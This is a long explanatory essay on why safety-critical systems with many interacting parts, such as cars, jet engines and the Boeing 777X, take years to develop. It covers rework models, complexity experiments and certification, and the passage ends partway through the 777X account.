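# Why safety-critical systems with many interacting parts take so long to develop

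## Interacting parts, safety-critical systems and development time: the basic ideas

Development time is the time from the decision to build a system to its first regular use, and it varies greatly between products. Developers of phone apps and web browsers release an improved version every few months or faster. A new airliner or medicine can take ten years, and many arrive late. According to Shefa and Topcu's study of a US Navy design team, *What is the Return on Investment of Digital Engineering* (2025), overruns recur across aerospace, defence, energy and car making.

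Many of the products that take long to develop are safety-critical systems, which means their failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. Their makers must show that deadly failures will be rare. Most of these systems also have parts that affect one another, so changing one part means changing others. Either fact could explain the long schedules, but so could regulation, lack of money or bad management. The cause matters because software that drafts a design in minutes saves little time on a project whose engineers are waiting for a test result or an official approval.

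### What a heavier battery does to a car

Suppose the designers of an electric car choose a heavier battery partway through development to give the car more range. The car's kinetic energy at any given speed rises in proportion to its mass, so the brakes must turn more energy into heat, and the crash structure (the parts of the body that crumple in a collision) must absorb more energy in the same length of metal. The springs and dampers must also carry a larger load. Piyush Karkare of Siemens told E-Mobility Engineering that the tyres, steering and traction control are affected too. Strengthening parts adds more weight, as does the crash-proof casing around the cells, and Motor1's *Why Are EVs So Heavy* describes the result as a vicious circle. The steel industry's WorldAutoSteel uses the phrase "mass begets mass". The effect also works in reverse, since a lighter car can have a smaller motor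 and suspension. The National Academies' *Assessment of Technologies for Improving Light-Duty Vehicle Fuel Economy* (2021) lists this saving as secondary mass reduction.

A car's battery, brakes, suspension and crash structure are components, parts that engineers can each design or change as a unit. Two components have an interaction when changing one affects the other. The battery and the brakes interact even though they never touch, because both depend on the car's weight. A system's coupling is the number and strength of its interactions.

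Rework is work done again because a change or a fault elsewhere made the first result invalid. The designers of a vehicle's suspension, for example, may have to redo it even though nobody made a mistake on it. Braha and Bar-Yam (2007), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Complex Product Development*, trace rework to teams that start before they have everything they need from other teams, and then repeat tasks as new inputs, revised assumptions and errors come to light. Waiting for complete information would avoid this repetition, but the teams would then have to work one after another.

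Finding out what needs redoing after a change is a separate task, which engineers call change-impact analysis. A designer interviewed for *It's a Complete Haystack* (2025), a study of computer-aided design, said "it takes a lot of time and effort to cascade a change" through a product's drawings. Researchers have begun to test language models on this task, and *LOGIC* (2026) is a benchmark of it for aircraft electrical systems.

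Carmakers also limit rework by designing the most complex parts first and then freezing those designs while they develop the rest of the car, as *Evaluating the Potential for Secondary Mass Savings in Vehicle Lightweighting* describes. Freezing the suspension design protects the schedule, but it also limits how heavy the battery can be. If the car turns out lighter than expected, the suspension stays heavier than necessary.

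### From components to an approved product

Integration is joining separately developed components, such as a car's new battery, brakes and suspension, and making them work together. Felipe Turetta, an engineer at the aircraft maker Embraer, explains in *A Practical Analysis on the Complexity of Aircraft Systems Architecture and Requirements Development* (2018) why this stage can produce unexpected behaviour. To keep ice off an aircraft's wing, a valve feeds it hot air from a duct. A second valve regulates the pressure in that duct, which also depends on what the engine is doing. A failed temperature sensor in the engine exhaust might therefore disturb the air supply in some conditions, and the engineer responsible for the duct may not know that the sensor can affect it. Engineers call such behaviour an unintended function. Since no requirement describes it, tests written from the requirements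 tend to miss it, and the industry has no accepted measure of when testers have searched enough for unintended functions.

A test cycle is one round of changing a system, trying it and learning the result. It can take seconds for a small program, or months if someone must build a prototype. Carmakers once had to build a prototype for each version of a part to learn how it affected noise and vibration. Simulation now removes much of that work, according to *Lightweighting Technology Developments* (2017), a briefing from the ICCT, a research group that studies transport emissions.

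Tests serve two purposes, verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, for instance that the heavier car still stops within the stated distance. Validation checks that the specified system does what is needed in real use. For example, a family driving a full car down a wet mountain road may need more than the specification requires. Early validation is weak, in Turetta's account, because the engineers have only written requirements to examine. Real validation comes near the end, when customers and regulators can try a nearly finished prototype, and by then faults cost far more to fix. Certification, an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules for its use, depends on the evidence from both verification and validation.

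### Counting the possible interactions

In a system of n parts, each part could interact with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is n(n − 1)/2. Ten parts give 45 pairs, 100 parts give 4,950, and a car with 10,000 parts has about 50 million. There are even more combinations if we include groups of three or more. Turetta calculates that an aircraft subsystem with 19 components has more than half a million possible combinations of two or more components.

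Engineers could not finish a car if they had to deal with every possible pair of parts, but real machines use only a tiny share of those pairs. Whitney (2004), in *Connectivity Limits of Mechanical Assemblies Modeled as Networks*, counted the physical contacts between parts in dozens of products and rarely found more than two per part, however large the product. A V-8 engine with 242 parts had 1.58 contacts per part, or about 380 in total, which is 1.3% of the 29,161 possible pairs.

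Part of the reason is geometry. A rigid part has six freedoms of movement, along three directions and around three axes. If one part in an assembly of n parts stays fixed, the others have 6(n − 1) freedoms in total. A joint that leaves β freedoms removes 6 − β, so the assembly becomes just rigid when the number of joints, g, satisfies g(6 − β) = 6(n − 1). For large n, that means 6/(6 − β) joints per part, which is 1 if every joint is rigid and 1.2 if every joint is a hinge. Joints beyond this number lock stress into the product, and it becomes hard to assemble or fails in use. Another reason is that manufacturers build in subassemblies, few of which have more than about a dozen parts, because much larger ones are too hard to test and diagnose.

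Counting contacts understates coupling, though. Whitney's count would miss the link between battery and brakes, since it runs through weight. Counting the information that passes between designers picks up more links, but still gives a low figure. Braha (2018), in *Complex Design Networks*, analysed a vehicle project in which 120 tasks exchanged 417 flows of information, 2.9% of the 14,280 possible. But the average path from one task to another was only 2.88 steps long, so a design network with few direct links can still carry a change to nearly any task in three or four steps.

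### Nearly decomposable systems

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) is still the standard reference on why most complex things have this sparse, clustered structure. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, called a system complex if it has many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way", so that knowing the parts and their laws does not make it easy to work out how the whole behaves. He observed that such systems usually consist of subsystems, which have subsystems of their own, and that interactions within a subsystem are much stronger than those between subsystems.

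Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after a few hours, but the rooms still differ. After some days the whole building is at one temperature. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-run changes.

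Simon used a parable to explain the advantage of building from stable subassemblies. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers often phone them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to take a call, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses at most a few parts' work when he takes a call. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Tempus finishes a watch without a call in about 44 of every million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but about nine in ten attempts at each succeed. Simon roughly estimated that Tempus needs 4,000 times as long. An exact calculation gives about 2.3 million part-additions per watch for Tempus and 1,200 for Hora, a ratio closer to 2,000, which still supports Simon's point.

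His other illustration, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, is closer to testing. A burglar who can only try the handle would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The click is a test of one component by itself, and the burglar needs fewer attempts because he never has to touch that dial again.

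Modular design aims for the same saving by making parts interact strongly inside modules and weakly, through fixed interfaces, between them. If the interface between battery and car includes a weight limit, the battery's designers can rearrange the cells without telling the other teams. But if the battery exceeds that limit, engineers have to redesign the suspension, even though they thought it was finished.

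### Many parts and many interactions

The number of parts is a poor guide to how hard a system is to develop. *Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2002) compared a microprocessor, a car and an airliner, using figures from the 1990s. The last column below multiplies people by years, which assumes that everyone stayed for the whole project.

| Product | Parts | People | Years | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
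| Microprocessor | 3 million | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| Car | 10,000 | 750–1,500 | 4 | 3,000–6,000 |
| Airliner | 3 million | 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 |

The car had a three-hundredth of the chip's parts but took three to seven times the work. Whitney attributes the difference to power. A chip's circuits pass signals, and a circuit that reads anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as zero is unaffected by small disturbances, so designers can combine a few verified types of device by the million and expect each to behave as it did alone. An engine or an airliner has to carry real power, and its side effects (heat, vibration, wear, cracks) are as strong as its intended effects and spread to other parts. A jet engine's rotor must be balanced to within a hundredth of a percent or it will explode. Designers also save weight by giving one part several functions, which adds to the difficulty. *Tradeoff Between Modularity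 and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products* (Hölttä, Suh and de Weck, 2005) likewise lists low weight and tight packaging among the constraints that can rule out a fully modular design.

The comparison makes the chip look somewhat easier to develop than it is, because the library of verified devices exists only after someone has developed and proved a manufacturing process, which can be long and costly. Interactions also explain only part of the gap, since the airliner, unlike the chip, carries passengers and must be certified.

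Some systems have no designer. Simon counted the human body, with its cells within tissues within organs, among his hierarchies, but a drug company has no design drawings for it. The company has to discover the interactions by experiment, and it cannot fix the liver's design or specify how the liver will interact with a drug. Climate scientists similarly design their models but not the climate. Regional power grids are only partly designed. Engineers designed the pieces, but the whole grew by joining smaller networks together and may have no consistent plan, as a paper on system architecture from MIT OpenCourseWare points out.

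### Why more people may not help

The formula for pairs applies to people as well as parts. Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, IBM's operating system of the 1960s. The project employed over 1,000 people at its peak, and the system came out late. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) drew a lesson from the project that is now known as Brooks's law, though he called it an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

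Brooks worked through a case in which three people have four months for a job of twelve person-months, but the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them, so that month yields two person-months of work and leaves seven. Someone must also divide the job again, into five parts instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. Brooks concluded that the product would be as late as if nobody had joined. Training alone would not cause that much delay, because five people would do the remaining seven person-months in 1.4 months and finish sooner than the original three would have. His conclusion requires the redivision and extra testing to add about three person-months of work, and he offered no measurement of that. His law is based on a manager's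 experience and a plausible mechanism. It applies most strongly to tightly coupled work, and he exempted tasks like picking cotton, which people can divide among themselves without talking to each other.

Brooks also reported that most of the projects he examined spent half their actual schedule on testing, though few had planned to. Debugging is largely sequential, and the subtle faults came from unexpected interactions between components that each worked correctly on its own.

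### Five possible causes

The long schedules of safety-critical systems have at least five candidate explanations.

1. Interactions cause rework. A change or a fault in one component sends the designers of others back to work they had finished.
2. Test cycles are slow. Each lesson costs a prototype, a flight or a clinical trial, however quickly engineers can think of the next change.
3. Makers have to prove that failures are rare, and a failure that is meant to happen almost never takes a great deal of testing to rule out.
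4. Rules and institutions take time. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicle electronics, requires makers to keep every requirement traceable, as *Ontology-supported Design Parameter Management for Change Impact Analysis* (2026) notes, and regulators need time to read what makers send them.
5. Money or management falls short. Shefa and Topcu put the Navy team's delays down to such things as passing information by hand, incomplete requirements and out-of-date records of what was on the ships. In their simulation, shared digital models cut the median project time by half, though no one has yet run the reformed process.

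One event can set off several of these at once. If the heavier battery arrives after the crash tests, the carmaker has to redesign the structure, build new prototypes, crash them, file the results and wait, and the project's records may show only a single delay of six months. A manager who had settled on the battery earlier would have avoided all of it, and a car with fewer interactions would have needed less redesign. Estimating how much of the six months is due to each cause therefore requires comparisons with the same kind of product under different rules or managers, or with a heavily coupled product whose failure kills nobody.

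## How interactions between parts add work: two models and an experiment

To work out how far the effects of a heavier battery will spread through a car, an engineer needs to know which parts affect which. Engineers usually record this in a design structure matrix, a square table with one row and one column for every component. A mark in a cell means that a change to the component in that column affects the component in that row. *When is complex too complex?* (de Weck, 2016) includes a matrix for the Wright brothers' aircraft, with 18 components, including the pilot, and 86 connections. Of these connections, 62 are physical joints, and the rest are flows of material, energy or information.

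The table can also list design tasks instead of components. A mark then means that the task in that row needs information from the task in that column. Smith and Eppinger (1995), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, used a simplified film camera as their example. Here are six of its eight tasks:

| Task | Specifications | Concept | Shutter | Viewfinder | Body | Film mechanism |
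|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | – | | | | | |
| Concept | X | – | | | | |
| Shutter | | X | – | X | X | X |
| Viewfinder | | | X | – | X | X |
| Body | | | X | X | – | X |
| Film mechanism | | | X | X | X | – |

Marks below the diagonal cause no trouble, because they show a task using results from tasks higher up the list, which are already complete. A mark above the diagonal means a task needs a result that does not exist yet. Planners can sometimes remove such marks by reordering the tasks. But the last four tasks here all need results from one another, so no order removes all the marks above the diagonal. The shutter's designers have to guess the shape of the body and redo some of their work if they guess wrong. A planner can add up the times for the specifications and the concept, since one follows the other, but cannot find the time for the four coupled tasks that way.

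### Rework between coupled tasks

To estimate how much work the coupled block takes, Smith and Eppinger replaced the marks with numbers. Each number is the share of the row's task that designers must redo if they completely redo the column's task. For example, designers who completely redesign the shutter must also redo 30% of the viewfinder. The last column below gives the total work on each task, counting the first pass as 1.

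| Task | Shutter | Viewfinder | Body | Film mechanism | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Viewfinder | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Body | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Film mechanism | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.4 |

In this model all four teams work at the same time and exchange results at the end of each round. After the first round, the viewfinder team has to redo 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.9 of its work. Its new design then causes more rework for the other teams, and their changes cause more for the viewfinder team in the next round. The amount of rework shrinks each time, but in total the four tasks need 3.1 times the first-pass work on average, even though no number in the table is above 0.5.

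If A is the matrix of these numbers and u is the list of first-pass work, the second round takes Au, the third takes A²u, and so on. The total is

u + Au + A²u + … = (I − A)⁻¹u,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the matrix version of the school formula 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

The school formula is enough when all the tasks are alike. If two tasks each send 40% of their work back to the other, r is 0.4 and the total is 1/0.6, or 1.67 times the first-pass work. If five tasks each send 20% to each of the other four, r is 0.8 and the total is 5 times the first-pass work. Adding a sixth task with the same links raises r to 1, so each round creates as much work as it finishes and the project never ends.

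For tasks that differ from one another, the largest eigenvalue of A takes the place of r. Once the pattern has settled, each round multiplies the remaining work by this number, which is 0.674 for the camera. If it reaches 1, the work never finishes. Smith and Eppinger interpret this to mean that no design can meet the specifications, or that the designers refuse to compromise. They suggest changing the specifications or abandoning the project.

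The ratio of total work to first-pass work depends on how many links each task has and how strong they are, not on the number of tasks by itself. If work on each of 100 tasks creates 20% as much rework in each of only two others, the total is 1.67 times the first-pass work, the same ratio as for three tasks that all affect each other that strongly.

Totals also become very sensitive to small changes in the shares as the eigenvalue approaches 1. In the five-task example, raising each share from 20% to 22% raises the total from 5 to 8.3 times the first-pass work. Managers can't estimate rework that precisely, so the model is poor at forecasting the length of tightly coupled projects.

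It also assumes that the shares stay the same from round to round. Smith and Eppinger argue that this matters little because most rework happens in the first few rounds. That is reasonable for loosely coupled tasks, but in the five-task example the first three rounds account for less than half of the total, so the result would depend heavily on whether the teams learned to anticipate each other.

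### Improvement by trial and error

A rework matrix describes one project, but the same kind of table can also help explain why some technologies improve faster than others over many product generations. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as n components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects d components, including itself. The model also works for other measures of performance that add up across components, such as weight.

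Each attempt at an innovation has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Use the design structure matrix to find the components that it affects. These form a cluster of d components.
3. Draw a new cost at random for every component in the cluster.
4. If the cluster's total cost has fallen, keep all the new costs. Otherwise keep all the old ones.

Because of the last step, a much better brake is no use if the suspension it requires costs more than the brake saves.

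The simplest case is a single component, where each attempt at improvement draws a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the new draw is lower with probability c. A lower draw lands halfway between 0 and c on average, saving c/2, so the expected saving per attempt is c × c/2 = c²/2. As the cost falls, improvements become rarer and smaller. The average cost after t attempts is exactly 1/(1 + t), so halving it requires about doubling the total number of attempts.

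An attempt on a cluster of d components succeeds only if their new costs add up to less than the old total, C. The probability of success is C^d/d!, which shrinks very quickly as d grows. If C is 0.1, an attempt on a single component succeeds one time in ten, while an attempt on a cluster of four succeeds about once in 240,000 tries. The average saving from a success is still proportional to C, so the expected fall in cost per attempt is proportional to C^(d+1). Solving dC/dt = −kC^(d+1), where k is a constant, gives a cost that eventually falls in proportion to t^(−1/d).

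McNerney and colleagues also allowed for components that are hard to improve even in isolation. They assumed that the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ for small c, so a higher γ means that good designs are rarer. The result becomes

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd*)),

where d* is the design complexity. It equals d if every component affects the same number of others.

Halving the cost therefore requires 2^(γd*) times as many attempts. With γ = 1, that is twice as many at d* = 1 and 16 times as many at d* = 4. Cutting the cost to a tenth takes 10 times as many attempts in the first case and 10,000 times as many in the second.

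The exponent does not depend on the number of components, n. The cost of a machine with more parts falls slowly for longer at the start, because each attempt changes only one cluster. It then falls at the same rate as that of a smaller machine with the same connectivity. This is consistent with Whitney's comparison of the microprocessor and the car, and is one argument for modular chip design.

#### Bottleneck components

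In real products, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can improve when someone changes it directly or changes another component whose cluster includes it, and it improves fastest through the smallest of these clusters. McNerney and colleagues take the size of this smallest cluster for each component and define d* as the largest of these sizes. In symbols, d* = max over i of (min over j of d_j), where i is any component, j is any component that affects i (including i itself), and d_j is the number of components that j affects.

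Suppose that engineers can improve a car's suspension only by changing the battery, brakes and body at the same time, but can improve every other part on its own. The other parts soon become cheap, and the suspension makes up most of the car's cost. In the long run, the whole car improves as slowly as if improving any part required changing four parts at once.

A single bottleneck also makes progress erratic. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-component design in which the slowest component's smallest cluster had four members and the next slowest's had two. The design's cost stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply. Costs fell more smoothly in a design with four equally slow components, because the fluctuations in those components' costs averaged out.

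The model assumes random search, but engineers know some physics, remember what failed last time and usually modify the present design instead of starting again. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better, and that this might change the model's predictions. The model also keeps the matrix fixed, whereas engineers can change it, for example by adding an interface that stops changes from spreading. The figure of 16 times as many attempts is therefore not a forecast for any actual machine. But even a skilled designer still has to find a change that is good for four components together.

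Attempts can also vary widely in how long they take. Sixteen times as many attempts may add little time if each is a computer simulation that runs in seconds, but could add decades if each is a flight test.

### A test using patents

McNerney and colleagues suggested comparing the matrices of different technologies with their historical rates of improvement. Basnet and Magee (2016) tried this in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, but found only one usable matrix for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew. To make more, they would have had to interview many engineers for each product, and some of the products were decades old.

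They used patents instead. For each of 27 technologies, they took the 100 most-cited patents and counted six words that tend to appear where inventors describe interactions: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They then compared how often these words appeared per 100,000 words with each technology's rate of improvement between 1976 and 2013, which ranged from 3% to 65% a year. An extension of the McNerney model predicts that this rate is inversely proportional to the number of interactions.

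The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), so the word count accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates, and most of the variation has some other source. When Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on 20 random selections of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Aircraft had the highest word count.

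The six words also probably don't measure interactions alone. MRI scanners had one of the lowest counts, but Basnet and Magee name an MRI machine among the complex products whose matrix would be very expensive to make. Inventors would also often use "fail" and "prevent" when a failure could kill someone. Aircraft patents may contain many of these words because aircraft have many interactions or because aircraft have to be safe, and the test cannot separate the two explanations. The test still makes it less likely that interactions have no effect on the pace of improvement.

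### Building plastic molecules

An experiment can control what people build, which a study of past technologies cannot. Sinha and de Weck (2013), in *Structural Complexity Quantification for Engineered Complex Systems and Implications on System Architecture*, defined a measure of a product's structural complexity and then timed people assembling objects that scored differently on it. The measure is

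C = C1 + C2C3.

C1 is the sum of the complexities of the individual components, which experts can score. C2 is the sum of the complexities of the connections between them. C3 depends on how the connections are arranged. If the connections are written as a matrix of ones and zeros, the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues is called the graph energy. C3 is the graph energy divided by the number of components.

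Sinha and de Weck's example is a small pumping system. A valve connects to a controller, a pump and a filter, and a motor connects to the controller and the pump. If every component and connection has a complexity of 1, then C1 is 5. C2 is 10, because each of the five connections appears in the matrix once in each direction. The graph energy is 5.6, so C3 is 5.6/5 = 1.12, and C is 5 + 10 × 1.12 = 16.2.

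The arrangement matters even when the numbers of parts and connections don't change. In another of their examples, a design in which every part connects to one central hub has a graph energy of 4.9, while a branching tree with the same number of parts and connections has 6.83.

They also applied the measure to two jet engines. The newer one has a gearbox between its fan and its turbine, which saves fuel and reduces noise. It has only 6% more components than the older engine (73 instead of 69), but its structural complexity is 40% higher because it has more connections (361 instead of 269) and they form a more tangled network. Some of the simplest parts had a large effect on the engine's complexity. An air cooler could affect it more than the high-pressure turbine rotor, which is far harder to make, because of how the cooler connects to the other parts.

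#### The build times

In the experiment, 17 people each received a ball-and-stick chemistry kit and pictures of 12 molecules with 3 to 46 atoms each. The clock ran until the model was correct, so the times include fixing mistakes. According to de Weck's lecture, average build time rose in proportion to C^1.48, so doubling the complexity, C, multiplied the time by about 2.8.

The exponent varied between versions of the experiment but was always well above 1, so building time grew faster than complexity. Sinha and de Weck found an exponent of 1.51 with eight people and five molecules. Sinha, Omer and de Weck (2013), in *Structural Complexity*, found 1.69 with 12 people and ten molecules, which would mean that doubling the complexity multiplies the time by 3.2. The differences between builders also grew faster than complexity, according to Sinha and de Weck (2016), in *Empirical Validation of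 Structural Complexity Metric and Complexity Management for Engineering Systems*. If engineering projects behave the same way, more complex projects take longer and are harder to schedule.

However, the more complex molecules were also bigger. Across the 12 molecules, C rose in proportion to the number of atoms to the power 1.08, so the number of atoms alone would have predicted the build times about as well. Three of the molecules had the same number of atoms and bonds in different arrangements, but their complexity ranged only from 3.4 to 4.0, and the formula predicts a difference in build time of about a quarter over that range. The experiment therefore shows that larger connected objects take disproportionately long to build, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of connections by themselves.

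#### The 2026 experiment

*Measuring Complexity at the Requirements Stage* (Vierlboeck, Pugliese and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment done on a computer. Twenty-three people with technical backgrounds each completed ten tasks in random order, joining model molecules into larger assemblies. The researchers compared the completion times with several measures of complexity. Spectral measures, such as graph energy, are calculated from the network's eigenvalues. Density is the share of possible connections that exist.

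The spectral measures of the finished assemblies had correlations of about 0.95 with completion time. Density had a correlation of −0.36, which was not statistically significant. Vierlboeck and colleagues say the difference arises because density doesn't depend on where the connections are. A network with a tight cluster can have the same density as one with evenly spread connections.

Network size could also explain the result. Graph energy usually rises as a network grows, while density usually falls, so a measure that tracks size would do well in this experiment even if it captured nothing about how the parts are arranged. The paper's figures support this explanation. Graph energy accounted for 61% of the variation in individual completion times, but only 23% after the researchers divided it by the number of components, which gives essentially Sinha and de Weck's C3. The correlation of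 0.95 also seems to come from average times for a handful of tasks, since its confidence interval, 0.76 to 0.99, is about as wide as eight data points would give.

The two experiments also produced different results for how time rises with complexity. Vierlboeck and colleagues found that a straight line fitted their graph-energy results, so time rose at a steady rate instead of accelerating. They attribute the difference to the set-up, including how they weighted the components and connections. Until someone resolves it, the exponent of 1.48 is better treated as a result for one kind of task than as a general law.

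### From plastic models to engineering programmes

A person building a plastic molecule has a picture of the finished object and parts that are certain to fit, and needs only minutes. Jet engine developers have to work out what the parts should be, discover interactions that no drawing shows, and show that the engine is safe. Most of these differences suggest that interactions between parts add more effort in real projects than the experiments indicate. But engineers also have simulations, experience and years to organise their work, which could reduce that effort.

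There is little direct evidence from real products. Sinha and de Weck plotted development cost against structural complexity and found exponents of 1.16 for a family of hair dryers and 1.3 for satellites. Each curve has only three data points, and they warn that the results are not statistically significant. In his lecture, de Weck used an exponent of about 1.5 to estimate that a jet engine with 42% more complexity would cost 69% more to develop. An exponent of 1.16 would give 50%. He did not compare his estimate with the engine maker's actual spending.

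Experiments in which people design something are closer to engineering than those in which they copy a picture. Typically, participants adjust several inputs until the outputs reach set targets, and each input may affect more than one output. In *Measuring the impact of scale and coupling on solution quality*, university students solved building-design problems of this kind, and the quality of their solutions fell exponentially as the number of variables rose. Coupling mattered about as much as size in problems with two or three variables, but less in larger ones. The effect of size conflicts with the McNerney model, in which the number of components does not affect the long-run rate. One possible reason is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, a limit that does not apply to a random search.

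Real projects also divide the work among many people. Grogan and de Weck (2016), in *Collaboration and Complexity*, found that working together took up about 50–60% of the time when two people shared a design task, and 60–80% when three did. The effect of team size did not depend on the size of the problem, whether or not the variables were coupled. Dividing the work may therefore cause some of the delay in a large programme, and making the product less coupled would not remove that delay.

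The most realistic evidence comes from General Motors, where Smith and Eppinger spent several months with the engineers who designed car brakes. The brake system had more than 100 design parameters, such as the width of the rotor (the disc that the brake pads grip), and 28 of them formed a block of interdependent parameters. The engineers described how important each link was, and Smith and Eppinger gave strong, medium and weak links the values 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05.

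According to the resulting matrix, an average parameter in the block would need 2.7 times its first-pass work. The car's rate of deceleration would need 7.2 times and the required force on the pedal 5.9 times, while the space set aside for the rear drum would need hardly any rework. Smith and Eppinger had no data on how long the tasks took, so they could not check these totals against the company's schedules. They found that the same groups of parameters still ranked highest after modest changes to the values.

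Two groups of parameters accounted for most of the rework. Those in the first group, which needed the most rounds, determine how quickly the car stops without skidding. The second group concerned heat and included rotor width and airflow under the car. Heat contributes to the noise, vibration and wear that the engineers already regarded as their main difficulties.

The stopping problem needed more rounds than the thermal problem, but it no longer had much effect on the schedule because General Motors engineers could get through the rounds quickly with a simulation that predicted stopping performance well. They had few such tools for heat and had to test brakes in a laboratory or on the road, so the thermal problem took longer. After the study, the company's brake group began a substantial research effort to build better thermal models. A good model would shorten each round, even if the interactions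 still caused just as many rounds.

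## An airliner: the Boeing 777X

Boeing launched the 777X at the Dubai Air Show in November 2013 and planned to put it into service in 2020, but in December 2026 airlines were still waiting for the first one. The aircraft is a stretched version of the 777, a large twin-engine jet that entered service in 1995. It has two GE9X engines and a long new carbon-composite wing with folding tips. The GE9X is the largest jet engine ever built, according to AviationPros' *Citing a Serious Flight Test Incident and Lack of Design Maturity*, a 2021 Seattle Times report. The first model, the 777-9, carries 426 passengers.

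The original 777 took less than five years from launch to service, although nearly everything about it was new. The 777X is taking about three times as long. Both aircraft have a huge number of interacting parts, so interactions alone cannot explain the difference.

### Six delays

The 777-9 first flew on 25 January 2020, according to AirInsight's *FAA is unwilling to certify the Boeing 777X*. Boeing had announced one delay by then, and five more followed.

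| Date of announcement | First delivery expected | Boeing's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 2020 | Original plan |
| October 2019 | Early 2021 | Wear in the GE9X's compressor |
| July 2020 | 2022 | The pandemic and stricter certification |
| January 2021 | Late 2023 | Certification requirements and weak demand |
| April 2022 | 2025 | More time needed for certification |
| October 2024 | 2026 | Development problems, a halt in test flights and a strike |
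| October 2025 | 2027 | Slow preparation and approval of certification analysis |

In July 2026 Boeing (2026) told investors that it still expected to deliver the first aircraft in 2027. In late October Tim Clark, president of Emirates, the largest customer, hoped to receive his first 777-9s in May or June 2027. Two weeks later he expected them near the end of 2027, the German site airliners.de reported in *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*. That same month, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay.

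Certification appears in most rows of the table, but the word can refer to several problems. The regulator may be slow to read the evidence, the evidence may be incomplete, or the design may still be changing.

### How the FAA certifies an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, first decides which rules a new design must meet, and writes special ones for features the existing rules don't cover. It did this in 2018 for the 777X's folding wingtips, because taking off with the tips still folded could be fatal.

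Boeing's engineers then list what could go wrong with the whole aircraft and trace each danger to the components that could cause it. Failures with worse outcomes have to be rarer, and one that would destroy the aircraft can be expected at most about once in a billion flight hours.

Suppliers test components separately before Boeing joins them in rigs on the ground. One type of rig connects real flight computers and hydraulics, so that engineers can see how they behave together without risking a crew. Another is a complete airframe that never flies, built so that engineers can bend its wings until they carry 150% of the highest load expected in service. The 777X's test airframe tore open at about 99% of that target in September 2019.

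Boeing's own crews make the first flights. Until the FAA grants a type inspection authorisation, its staff don't join the flights and Boeing cannot start collecting certification data in flight. For the 777X, the FAA split this authorisation into phases. Boeing has to submit analysis for each phase and wait for approval before starting it. A problem with the paperwork for one phase can therefore delay tests of systems that are ready.

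A twin-engine airliner also needs approval under the ETOPS rules to fly routes that take it far from an airport. If one engine fails over an ocean, the other may have to carry the aircraft for several hours. To get this approval before the aircraft enters service, the engine maker runs an engine through 3,000 simulated flights. The aircraft maker then flies the aircraft as an airline would, including long diversions on one engine. The original 777 had ETOPS approval when it entered service, and airlines that want the 777X for long ocean crossings would have little use for it without that approval.

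### The 737 MAX crashes

Two 737 MAX crashes changed how the FAA does this work. They happened within five months of each other, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, and killed 346 people (*Airlines will have to wait longer on next gen Boeing 777 jet*, a Reuters report published by Skift, 2021).

The crashes began with an interaction between components. Boeing had fitted the 737 with larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage indicated too steep an angle. The software used only one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The software met its specification, so verification alone would not have revealed the danger.

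The FAA had also left much of the checking to Boeing employees it authorised to act on its behalf. This spares the agency from hiring thousands of specialists, but those employees work for the company they are checking. DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton (2021), three members of Congress, gave an example in a letter to the head of the FAA. An alert meant to warn MAX pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work, and a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to postpone the repair. Boeing argued that the fault did not affect safety.

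Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that limited what the FAA could delegate and required makers to disclose more about software that can move the flight controls. The FAA also began using its own inspectors to approve newly built single-aisle jets, according to Cargo Facts. European regulators promised to give the 777X extra scrutiny of their own.

### The flight controls in 2021

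On 8 December 2020 the nose of a 777-9 pitched abruptly during a test flight without a command from the pilots. The aircraft landed safely. Boeing investigated, prepared a software fix and told its test pilots how to avoid a repeat in the meantime.

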